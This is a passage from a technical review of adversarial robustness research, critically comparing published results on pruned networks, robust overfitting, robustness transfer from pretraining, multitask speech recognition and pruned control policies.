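Some HYDRA networks beat their dense parents. On SVHN, a wide ResNet's robust accuracy rose from 60.1% to 62.8% with 90% of its weights removed. Certified accuracy also rose in three of four small convolutional networks at the same sparsity, by 0.9 to 1.8 points at a budget of 2/255. Gradient masking can't explain the certified gains, because certified accuracy comes from a proof. But the proof method, which tracks the range of values each unit can take, may give tighter bounds when fewer connections feed into each unit. The networks could then be easier to certify without being harder to attack. Removing the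 smallest weights gave nearly the same gains, so the gains don't depend on HYDRA's choice of weights.

The pruned networks also get more training than the dense networks they come from. Sehwag and colleagues trained the dense networks for 100 epochs, then spent 20 epochs learning the mask and another 100 fine-tuning. In another experiment, they learned a mask that removed half the weights of an ordinarily trained VGG16 and left the rest unchanged, which raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 43.5%. Learning a mask on attacked images is therefore a powerful form of adversarial training. A fair dense baseline would get extra adversarial training too, as the baseline in the multi-task comparison by Mao and colleagues should have.

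### Re-testing pruned networks with AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning a network while preserving its robustness. Only nine had originally been evaluated with AutoAttack. The other 17 had been evaluated mainly with PGD, sometimes with fewer than ten steps. None had been evaluated with a full robustness curve.

Piras and colleagues then re-tested the 11 implementations they could use, although their tables list only ten methods. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Where a paper had reported only PGD results, the new figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points lower, sometimes even when the original network was sparser. These are some of the ResNet18 results on CIFAR-10:

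| Method | Dense parent | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| RADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| Smallest weights removed | not reported | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Smallest removed, with layer quotas | not reported | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |

RADMM is the benchmark's name for Ye and colleagues' method. HARP learns scores as HYDRA does, but it also learns how sparse each layer should be instead of removing the same share of every layer, as HYDRA does. At 99% sparsity, HARP was almost seven points ahead of HYDRA. Setting each layer's sparsity with a formula that takes little compute also improved plain magnitude pruning by 2.5 points at 90% sparsity, enough to beat some more complicated methods. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results for random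 pruning.

On CIFAR-10, pruning usually reduced robustness. The benchmark includes the dense parent networks for five pruning methods on each of two architectures. At 90% sparsity, nine of the ten pruned networks were less robust than their parents. The exception, a VGG16 pruned with HYDRA, gained one point.

Results differed on SVHN, where half of the eight available comparisons favoured the sparse network. The robust accuracy of HARP's ResNet18 rose from 42.08% to 45.39% at 90% sparsity. But HARP's dense network was a weak baseline. HYDRA's dense ResNet18 reached 44.67%, only 0.7 points below HARP's sparse network. Piras and colleagues also had trouble training several methods on SVHN, and drew their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10.

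Removing filters usually reduced robust accuracy more than removing individual weights. At 90% sparsity, HARP's ResNet18 had 41.59% robust accuracy after filter pruning and 45.40% after weight pruning. For RADMM, the figures were 37.30% and 43.68%. This fits the finding by Barsbey and colleagues that concentrating weights in a few filters does harm even after adversarial training. However, TwinRep, a method that builds each weight matrix by multiplying two others value by value, did slightly better with filter pruning than with weight pruning.

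Among HARP, HYDRA and Flying Bird, the most robust method also depended on the perturbation budget. HARP did best at small budgets, Flying Bird usually did best near 8/255, and HYDRA did best at large budgets.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

The best argument for sparsity in adversarial training is that it protects against robust overfitting. When a network trains on adversarial examples for a long time, its robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, but its robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls. Clean accuracy can keep improving meanwhile, so a developer who watches only clean accuracy won't notice the fall.

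In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a dense ResNet-18 reached 51.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but fell to 43.61% by the end of its 200 training epochs, while its clean accuracy rose from 81.15% to 83.38%. They reasoned that a sparse network should lose less robust accuracy because it has less capacity to memorise the training images.

The two main approaches tested were Robust Bird and Flying Bird. Robust Bird first trains a network briefly on clean images, until the set of largest weights stops changing much. It then removes the other weights, resets the remaining ones to their starting values and begins adversarial training. Flying Bird keeps changing the connections, as described above. A variant called Flying Bird+ also adjusts the number of connections, removing more if the network seems to be overfitting.

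The obvious alternative is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on a set of held-out images. Chen and colleagues report both that version and the last one, so it's possible to compare early stopping with sparsity directly. The sparse networks here have 80% of their weights removed:

| Network | PGD, best version | PGD, last version | AutoAttack, best version | AutoAttack, last version |
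| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 51.10% | 43.61% | 47.41% | 41.59% |
| Robust Bird | 50.18% | 46.10% | 45.90% | 42.45% |
| Flying Bird | 51.62% | 46.37% | 47.55% | 43.57% |
| Flying Bird+ | 51.70% | 47.51% | 47.06% | 44.09% |

Without early stopping, sparsity improves accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 2.5 points. Early stopping raises the dense network's accuracy by 5.8 points. When both kinds of network use early stopping, the best sparse one leads by only 0.14 points under AutoAttack. Early stopping alone therefore gives nearly all of the gain, and sparse networks also need it to reach their best accuracy.

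Chen and colleagues also emphasise that sparsity narrows the gap in robust accuracy between the training and test images. A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because a network can narrow it by doing worse on the training images. At 5% of the original size, the small dense network had the narrowest gap of all, at 7.9 points, but its best robust accuracy was only 46.0%.

The protection also did not extend to a much larger network. A dense WideResNet-34-10 lost 7.9 points between its best and last versions, while one with 80% of its weights removed lost 8.5 points under either Flying Bird method. WideResNet-34-10 has about four times as many weights as ResNet-18, so even a very sparse version may have enough capacity to overfit.

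If sparsity helps mainly by limiting overfitting, it should help less when there is more training data. HYDRA's results are consistent with this. With the standard CIFAR-10 training set, removing 90% of a VGG16's weights raised its robust accuracy from 44.2% to 45.1%. With about 500,000 extra images, the same amount of pruning lowered it from 51.9% to 49.5%. The training method also changed, so the extra data may not be the reason for the difference.

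The reduction in computation is a clearer benefit. Training with Flying Bird+ took 84% fewer operations than training the dense network, with almost the same robust accuracy. Ordinary hardware can't take full advantage of scattered zero weights, so the saving in time would be smaller.

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, another study proved a link between sparse weights and robustness and found that sparsity makes adversarially trained networks more robust. They report that it also found that pruning does no harm in some settings, which is a much weaker claim but fits the other results better.

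### S2AP and a conflicting re-run of HARP

In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how methods such as HYDRA and HARP choose which weights to keep. In these methods, a tiny change in the scores can push one weight below the cut-off and another above it, so the mask may keep changing during the search. S2AP makes the search steadier by favouring scores for which small changes raise the loss only a little. At each step, it shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the update there, and then removes the shift.

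For comparison, the paper also includes new runs of the original HARP. These conflict with the earlier benchmark, although Giorgio Piras led both studies. The robust figures are for ResNet18 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, clean | SVHN, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, 2024 benchmark | 81.30% | 49.48% | 90.70% | 42.08% |
| HARP at 90%, 2024 benchmark | 83.38% | 45.40% | 92.96% | 45.39% |
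| Dense, 2025 paper | 81.55% | 49.36% | 90.70% | 42.08% |
| HARP at 90%, 2025 paper | 81.62% | 49.47% | 91.61% | 40.14% |

In the benchmark, pruning lowered robustness on CIFAR-10 and raised it on SVHN. In the new runs, pruning made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered robustness on SVHN. The standard deviations in the 2025 paper are below one point, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain differences of four or five points.

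Robust overfitting might explain the CIFAR-10 figures. In the benchmark, HARP's clean accuracy rose two points while its robust accuracy fell four, the same pattern Chen and colleagues saw when adversarial training went on too long. But robust overfitting can't explain the SVHN figures, since clean and robust accuracy both rose in the benchmark. Until someone finds the cause, HARP's results are poor evidence for either side.

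S2AP raised HARP's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50.34%, one point above the dense network. Most of the gain over HARP probably comes from fine-tuning, because the S2AP mask was only 0.2 points better than the original HARP mask before fine-tuning and 0.9 points better afterwards. S2AP's fine-tuning also differs from HARP's because it makes small worst-case changes to the weights as well as to the images. The paper reports no dense network trained this way, so it doesn't show that the sparse network is better than a dense one with equally good training.

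Pruning lowered robust accuracy much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which is an easier task. A dense ResNet50 had 36.8% robust accuracy on ImageNet. HARP with S2AP reached 34.6% after removing 80% of the weights and 25.6% after removing 90%. Shorter fine-tuning than on CIFAR-10 may explain some of the loss, but the result also fits the idea that networks need more of their weights for harder tasks.

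### Sparsity beside data and training

Training methods and data often matter more than sparsity. In Piras and colleagues' benchmark, dense ResNet18s trained on the same dataset and tested with the same attack had robust accuracies from 43.50% to 49.48%, depending on how they were trained. In Sehwag and colleagues' experiments, a better training method and extra images raised a dense VGG16's accuracy under PGD from 44.2% to 51.9%. Replacing the VGG16 with a wide ResNet added another 5.3 points, while removing 90% of the VGG16's weights lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points.

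Comparisons between papers can therefore be misleading. HARP's 90%-sparse ResNet18 had 45.40% robust accuracy in the benchmark, higher than the 44.42% of the dense network that RADMM started from. But HARP itself started from a dense network whose robust accuracy was four percentage points higher than that of its sparse one.

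## Whether robustness gained in pretraining carries over to later tasks

Training on a new task after multi-task pretraining may overwrite what the network learned from earlier tasks. Joint training avoids this because the network learns all its tasks together. Mao and colleagues tested only joint training, so their results are not evidence for or against multi-task pretraining.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, compared a network that learned rotation prediction in pretraining with one that learned it alongside classification, using adversarial training throughout. The pretrained network's robust accuracy was 0.74 points lower, but its clean accuracy was 1.97 points higher. It also did better, by 1 to 6.5 points, against 12 kinds of attack that neither network had trained on.

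### How a representation limits later robustness

A pretrained model can pass on robustness if its internal representation moves little when an attacker changes the input. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, write the network as f(x) = W g(x), where g turns an image into features and the last layer W turns features into scores. They define the adversarial sensitivity of g as

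S = average over images of the largest ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ within the budget.

Computing S takes no labels, so a developer can measure it on images from a new task before training for that task. For the cross-entropy loss, they prove that on any set of images

average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ 2 · w · S,

where w is the ℓ2 length of the longest row of W. They also prove that a prediction y survives every allowed change if g never moves further than

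the smallest value, over the other classes j, of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂.

This is the margin / L guarantee applied to the last layer alone.

They tested the theory on two adversarially pretrained models, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. Linear probing trains a new last layer and leaves g unchanged, while full fine-tuning updates every weight. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenery):

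| Pretraining | New task | S before transfer | Linear probe, clean | Linear probe, robust | Full fine-tuning, clean | Full fine-tuning, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 94.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0% | 56.2% | 95.1% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 90.1% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 98.6% | 38.4% |
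| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% | 0.0% | 95.7% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 93.9% | 85.8% |

The second model's sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet images and 12 times as high on CIFAR-10, where a linear probe kept little robustness. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the change in the kind of image, because they had to enlarge the small CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images to ImageNet's resolution. A representation can therefore be robust on the images it was trained on without being robust on other kinds.

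The bounds are loose. For the first row of the table, the first bound allows the loss to rise by up to 8.6 under attack, but the loss rose by only 0.74. The second result guaranteed that 13.4% of predictions would withstand the attack, and 42.2% did.

S also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature and halving W doubles S without changing any predictions, so S can compare two datasets for one model but not two models. The ImageNet model had a higher S than the CIFAR-100 model on Intel Image, yet kept more robustness. The advice to keep W small has a similar problem. Penalising large weights cut the rise in loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.74 to 0.46, but smaller weights shrink all the scores, which can reduce the rise in loss without preventing any wrong predictions.

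### What fine-tuning does to the representation

Full fine-tuning changes g, so the S measured beforehand no longer applies. When the CIFAR-100 model was fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, S rose from 0.98 to 8.93 and robust accuracy fell almost to zero, although clean accuracy rose by 23 points. The ImageNet model became more robust when fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, because its representation had handled those images badly before fine-tuning. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high S may indicate that a model needs full fine-tuning, but six pairings are weak evidence for a rule.

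Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked the loss of robustness during fine-tuning. They started from a vision transformer with ordinary pretraining on 14 million ImageNet images and fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, robust accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose to about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. Even the 25% peak is low, given that the perturbation budget was one eighth of the usual one. The early rise is partly due to the model learning the new classes, since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Methods that adjust the attention layers lost robustness slightly more slowly than full fine-tuning.

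Both robustness and vulnerability tend to carry over to later tasks when the pretrained representation is frozen. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports high correlations between models' robustness on ImageNet and their robustness after linear probing on other tasks. MoCoV3, for example, lost 54% of its accuracy under attack on ImageNet and 56% on the later tasks. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers attackers who download a public encoder and use it to build adversarial examples against any model based on it, including fine-tuned ones. The vulnerability of Barsbey and colleagues' compressible networks also carried over to later tasks.

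### Ordinary and adversarial pretraining

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a wide ResNet on a lower-resolution copy of ImageNet, then adversarially fine-tuned it for five epochs. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was 57.4% on CIFAR-10, against 45.8% for a network adversarially trained from scratch, and 33.5% against 24.3% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy hardly differed. Removing the 153 ImageNet classes most related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only about one point, so the benefit doesn't depend on having seen the same objects before.

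Some of the 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 may come from avoiding robust overfitting. The network trained from scratch spent 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images, while the pretrained network spent only five epochs on them. Comparing the pretrained network with an early-stopped baseline would show how much of the gain comes from pretraining.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining without an attacker gave no substantial robustness. Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds of pretraining more fully in their 2020 experiments. They used CIFAR-10 images for both stages, and three pretraining tasks that need no labels: Selfie (choosing the patch that fills a gap in the image), rotation and jigsaw. Partial fine-tuning froze the pretrained blocks and trained the rest of the network. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was:

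| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Full, adversarial | 47.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Ordinary | Full, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Full, adversarial | 50.4% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Adversarial | Partial, ordinary | 6.3% | 18.2% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial | Partial, adversarial | 37.7% | 45.1% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial | Full, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
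| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 51.1% | 50.4% | 49.6% |

Full fine-tuning on clean images erased all the robustness gained from adversarial pretraining. With full adversarial fine-tuning, pretraining added two to four points, but ordinary pretraining did slightly better than adversarial pretraining on two of the three tasks. Chen and colleagues credit adversarial pretraining with speeding up fine-tuning, which took 46 to 50 epochs instead of 99. But it took 45 to 60 after ordinary pretraining, so most of the speedup doesn't depend on the pretraining being adversarial. Adversarial pretraining has a clear benefit only when later training leaves most of the network unchanged.

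Chen and colleagues' results may conflict with those of Hendrycks and colleagues because of the length of fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs, which gives a network with ordinary pretraining little time to become robust. Chen and colleagues used at least nine times as many.

### Whether more pretraining tasks help

Chen and colleagues also pretrained one network on all three tasks, using the same images as for one task. In a second version, they added a term meant to make the tasks' input gradients perpendicular, the condition under which gradients partly cancel in Mao and colleagues' theory. All these networks had full adversarial fine-tuning:

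| Pretraining tasks | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfie | 86.0% | 51.1% |
| Rotation | 85.7% | 50.4% |
| Jigsaw | 83.7% | 48.8% |
| All three | 84.4% | 49.5% |
| All three, with the gradient term | 83.0% | 52.2% |
| Three separate networks, predictions averaged | 86.0% | 54.6% |

Pretraining on Selfie, rotation and jigsaw together gave lower robust accuracy than pretraining on Selfie or rotation alone. Adding the gradient term raised robust accuracy to 1.2 points above Selfie alone, but lowered clean accuracy by three points. The gain is small relative to the uncertainty in the figures, since the paper's two results for jigsaw, 49.6% and 48.8%, differ by 0.8 points. The experiment used the same images for one task as for three, but pretraining on three tasks probably took more computation because each task needs its own attack on every batch. Averaging the outputs of three separately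 trained networks worked better than pretraining one network on three tasks, although it triples the computation needed for every prediction.

Recent tests of pretrained vision models cover far more models but don't isolate the effect of the number of tasks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned 40 pretrained models on six datasets and tested them with AutoAttack in three norms and with noise, blur and other common distortions. Ordinary supervised pretraining did best when fine-tuning had enough computation. Adversarial pretraining did better when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer, much as Chen and colleagues' results would suggest. But the models differed in architecture and in pretraining data, which ranged from ImageNet to two billion captioned images.

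The same problem affects *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which finds that image encoders adversarially pretrained on captioned web images do better than encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. The encoders pretrained on web images were also larger and were trained on more data and a different task. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, but their training procedures also differ.

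*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on four datasets and attacked them with perturbation budgets up to 0.5. The ResNet50 never fell below 23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture the same grey, which leaves any classifier with 10% accuracy. The attack therefore missed many adversarial examples, and the results are poor evidence about which pretrained model is safest.

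A theoretical study does vary the number of tasks. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, considers models that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without changing any weights. Each task is to tell apart two overlapping clouds of points, and the tasks differ only in how the clouds are rotated. The attacker changes the point to be classified, within an ℓ2 budget, but not the examples. With adversarial pretraining on T tasks, each with N examples, the error under attack exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most a constant times

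1/√T + 1/N.

After ordinary pretraining, a gap generally remains however many tasks and examples the model gets, because ordinary training weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. This can favour weak but consistent features that an attacker can easily reverse. Suppose two features have means of 1 and 0.1 and variances of 1 and 0.01. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10, whereas the best weights against an attacker with a budget of about 0.51 are 0.5 and 0.1. The ordinary classifier has an error of 8% on clean inputs and 99% under attack, while the robust one has 15% and 31%.

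In this theory and in Kumano's simulations, each new task comes with its own data. If the total were instead fixed at M = TN examples, the bound would become 1/√T + T/M. Ignoring the unknown constants, this suggests that adding tasks would help only until T reaches about (M/2)^(2/3). Beyond that point, the harm from having fewer examples per task would outweigh the benefit of more tasks.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers on pairs of image classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy was 62.4% after adversarial pretraining and 23.8% after ordinary pretraining. The attacks changed a compressed description of each image rather than its pixels, so these figures aren't comparable with the others in this section. Both models were pretrained on the same number of tasks, so the comparison tests the effect of adversarial pretraining, not of task number.

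### Multitasking and damaged weights

*Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure* (Daras, Raoof and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) did hold the amount of training data fixed, but it tested damage to the network instead of altered inputs. The researchers compared two models with the same architecture, a version of the small language model GPT-2. One was trained on English and Greek Wikipedia and the other on English alone. They then deleted attention weights at random, removed the smallest ones, or added random noise. The bilingual model started out worse but deteriorated more slowly, and eventually did better than the English-only model.

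They then fine-tuned both models on language-understanding tasks and deleted weights at random. The tasks below are judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), recognising paraphrases (MRPC) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA, scored by a correlation):

| Weights deleted | SST-2, English | SST-2, bilingual | MRPC, English | MRPC, bilingual | CoLA, English | CoLA, bilingual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
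| 0% | 90.8% | 86.2% | 82.8% | 77.4% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 15% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 61.9% | 73.0% | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 80.6% | 84.7% | 37.7% | 65.3% | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 45% | 65.1% | 77.3% | 31.6% | 32.8% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The English model scored higher than the bilingual one at every level on CoLA and at nearly every level on RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another. Both models started from an English GPT-2, so the bilingual one had to learn a new language and vocabulary from the same amount of text.

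Daras and colleagues explain the effect by smaller weights. In the attention layer they measured, the bilingual models' squared weights summed to about 14% less. Their theory covers linear models in which T tasks share a representation with fewer dimensions than there are tasks. Each task has a vector of ideal weights, and C is the matrix of these vectors. With noise of variance σ² in the representation's weights,

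average error = error without noise + σ² · (sum of the k largest squared singular values of C) / T,

where k is the number of shared dimensions. If the tasks differ enough, the last factor falls as T grows. When tasks overlap heavily, extra tasks bring no benefit.

The paper's example has perpendicular task vectors of length 1 and a single shared dimension. The error is 1/2 + σ²/2 for two tasks and 2/3 + σ²/3 for three. The three-task model has the lower error only when σ² exceeds 1, and both errors are then above 1, the error of a model that always outputs zero. The formula gives the same result for any tasks whose vectors have equal length. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the bilingual GPT-2 overtook the other model on SST-2 while both still worked well.

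The example also shows why we can conclude little about adversarial examples from these results. Adding a third task changes the shared solution from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For the input (1, 0, 0), the score falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the ℓ2 change to the input needed to bring the score to zero falls from 0.71 to 0.58. The model becomes less sensitive to noise in its weights but easier to attack through this input.

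### Sparsity and several tasks in one experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both sparsity and the number of pretraining tasks and then test the networks on adversarial inputs. Two papers come close. One of them, *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), combines sparsity with adversarial pretraining. It converts ordinary networks into spiking ones, whose units communicate in pulses, and removes 90% of the connections. Stronger adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 26.1% to 40.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.5% to 83.2%. That comparison kept sparsity at 90%, and the paper did not vary the number of tasks.

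In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks jointly on five tasks, such as adding and multiplying binary numbers. They varied sparsity by penalising the absolute size of the weights, then silenced each weight in turn to see which tasks it served. With a stronger penalty, weights in the deeper layers specialised, while the first layer stayed largely shared across tasks. The deepest hidden layer's specialisation score, which rises as weights serve fewer tasks, increased from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one.

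If sparsity gives each task its own weights, discarding a task after pretraining might leave less of its influence behind than in a dense network. This separation might also make the tasks' gradients less alike, which would help against attacks on all the tasks at once. Both possibilities remain untested, because Shi and colleagues had no pretraining stage and measured how the networks organised their tasks, not how they responded to adversarial examples.

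## Evidence from speech, language and control

Outside image recognition, both the attacker's limits and the measure of success change. In speech recognition, an attacker adds faint noise to a recording, perhaps to make the system transcribe a particular false sentence. In robot control, an attacker alters the sensor readings, and researchers measure the damage by how much reward the robot loses. Words are separate symbols, so text has no equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel. Researchers therefore often test language models on fixed collections of altered sentences. These are closer to transfer attacks than to PGD because nobody has fitted them to the model being tested.

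### Speech recognition trained on several tasks

Żelasko and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, distinguish attacks that only spoil a transcript from attacks that make the system produce a transcript the attacker chose. Das and Chau (2022), in *Hear No Evil*, studied the second kind and found that multi-task training made these attacks harder.

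Das and Chau fine-tuned a pretrained speech recogniser on about 260,000 English recordings and attacked it on about 1,000 others. The recogniser has a shared encoder and up to three outputs. Two transcribe speech. The CTC (connectionist temporal classification) output labels each short stretch of audio, while the decoder generates the transcript piece by piece, using the whole recording at each step. The third output classifies the speaker's accent as American or Indian.

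The attack was white-box PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, a step size of 0.05 and up to 2,000 steps. For each recording, the attacker tried to make the recogniser output a meaningless sentence about as long as the real one. The score is the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, which is the number of word changes needed to turn the recogniser's output into that sentence, as a percentage of the sentence's length. A score of zero means the output matched the attacker's sentence exactly, so a higher score means a more robust recogniser.

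| Trained on | Output used | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTC | CTC | 37.53 | 15.19 | 7.14 |
| Decoder | Decoder | 93.35 | 72.31 | 49.79 |
| CTC and decoder | Both | 61.55 | 37.49 | 20.40 |
| CTC and decoder | Decoder | 99.95 | 81.29 | 63.29 |
| Decoder and accent | Decoder | 97.60 | 78.07 | 57.75 |
| All three | Decoder | 100.65 | 85.06 | 67.04 |

After 2,000 steps, the three-task recogniser scored 17.25 points above the decoder trained alone and 59.90 points above CTC trained alone. The paper's abstract gives both figures, but the larger one mostly reflects a weak baseline, since the decoder trained alone scored 42.65 points above CTC.

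Of the other 17.25 points, 13.50 came from adding CTC, a second way of learning to transcribe, to the decoder, and 3.75 came from then adding accent classification. When accent was the only extra task, its effect ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 8.0, depending on its weight in training. For their later experiments, Das and Chau used the weight that had done best under attack, and they report no repeated runs, so some of the accent task's benefit may be luck.

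An extra output can also do harm. When the recogniser combined CTC and decoder predictions at test time, it scored less than half as high as the decoder alone, because the attacker could steer the CTC output and override the decoder. The extra task helped only when Das and Chau discarded its output after training. The attacker then targets a single output, so the theory of cancelling gradients can't explain the gain.

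Unlike in Mao and colleagues' segmentation results, the gain grew as the attack got longer, from 7.3 points at 500 steps to 17.25 at 2,000. But every score was still falling at 2,000 steps. By interpolation, the decoder alone had fallen to the three-task recogniser's final score after about 1,200 steps, so the extra tasks may only have slowed the attack.

Das and Chau report no adaptive attack, such as one that uses the discarded CTC output to try to steer the shared encoder. They also didn't use Auto-PGD or a gradient-free attack. A high score doesn't mean that the transcript was right, since gibberish would also score about 100. Das and Chau mention similar trends in the ordinary word error rate under attack, but give no figures.

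### A certificate for pruned control policies

A control policy is a network that reads the state of its surroundings and chooses an action. Reinforcement learning trains it to collect as much reward as possible. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, consider an attacker who alters the policy's readings by at most ε at every step, while the real state stays as it is. The robustness gap is the reward that the policy expects without an attacker minus the reward it expects against the worst possible one. They prove that

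robustness gap ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε.

Here α depends on the size of the rewards and on how far ahead the policy looks, and c depends on how random its actions are. L̃ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. It multiplies together one number per layer, the smaller of

‖W‖_F and √(largest column sum × largest row sum),

where the sums are of absolute weights. Deleting a weight can't increase either quantity, so pruning can't increase the bound.

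The proof assumes a feedforward network whose surviving weights stay fixed and a policy that draws its actions either from a normal distribution with a fixed spread or from a softmax over a list of options.

A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. If two hidden units each copy a sensor reading s, and the output layer gives them weights of 1 and −1, the output is always zero and altering the sensor does nothing. Pruning the −1 makes the output equal to s, so an attacker who alters the sensor controls the output. L̃ falls from 2 to 1.41, but the true Lipschitz constant rises from 0 to 1. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a tighter, local version of their bound need not shrink under pruning. Yet they write in their conclusion that pruning "can never reduce robustness", which is much stronger than what they prove.

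The bound is also too loose to rule out any real loss. With the paper's settings, α · c is about 79,000 times the largest possible reward per step, whereas no attack can cause a loss of more than 200 times that reward. For the hopper, one of the simulated robots in the experiments, ε was 0.075, and the bound falls below that limit only if L̃ is less than about 0.034. A policy that insensitive would hardly respond to its surroundings. In the extreme case, deleting every weight closes the gap completely because the policy then ignores its readings.

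Pedley and colleagues account for this drawback in another theorem, which bounds the pruned policy's shortfall under attack by the sum of three terms: the dense policy's shortfall without an attacker, a penalty that grows with the size of the deleted weights, and the bound on the robustness gap. They therefore expect a moderate level of sparsity to work best.

The tests used three simulated robots, whose policies had two hidden layers of 256 units. Pruning took place during training, so the dense and sparse policies trained for the same length of time, which makes the comparison fairer than most comparisons on images. The dense baseline was also trained with a penalty for changing its actions when its readings change slightly. Four attacks altered the readings within an ℓ∞ limit. One added random noise, and the other three used the policy or an estimate of future reward to choose the worst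 change.

The table gives the average reward under attack relative to the dense policy, with the sparsity in brackets:

| Pruning method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest weights | 1.26 (30%) | 1.24 (70%) | 1.23 (90%) |
| Smallest weights, with pruned weights still updated | 1.22 (90%) | 0.90 (70%) | 1.28 (50%) |
| Least important weights by a gradient estimate | 1.28 (85%) | 1.13 (30%) | 1.26 (85%) |
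| Random | 1.33 (90%) | 1.37 (30%) | 1.35 (85%) |

Pruning raised the reward under attack in 11 of the 12 cases and lowered it in the other. Pedley and colleagues chose the sparsity for each case after seeing the results, picking the level with the best average of clean and attacked reward, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. They call random pruning the least reliable method, but it did best on all three robots in this table.

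The results also varied widely between training runs. Pedley and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and report the worst seed separately. The worst seed scored below the dense baseline in seven of the 12 cases. On Walker2d, it fell to 0.53 of the baseline with the smallest weights removed and to 0.22 with the variant that keeps updating them. It is unclear from the paper whether the dense figure also comes from a worst seed, so these ratios may exaggerate the harm. Even so, they don't support the paper's claim that the gains persist across training runs.

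On the hopper, pruning helped most against attacks designed to change the policy's actions as much as possible, and less against those designed to lead it into states with a low expected reward. Pedley and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

### Pruned language models and altered text

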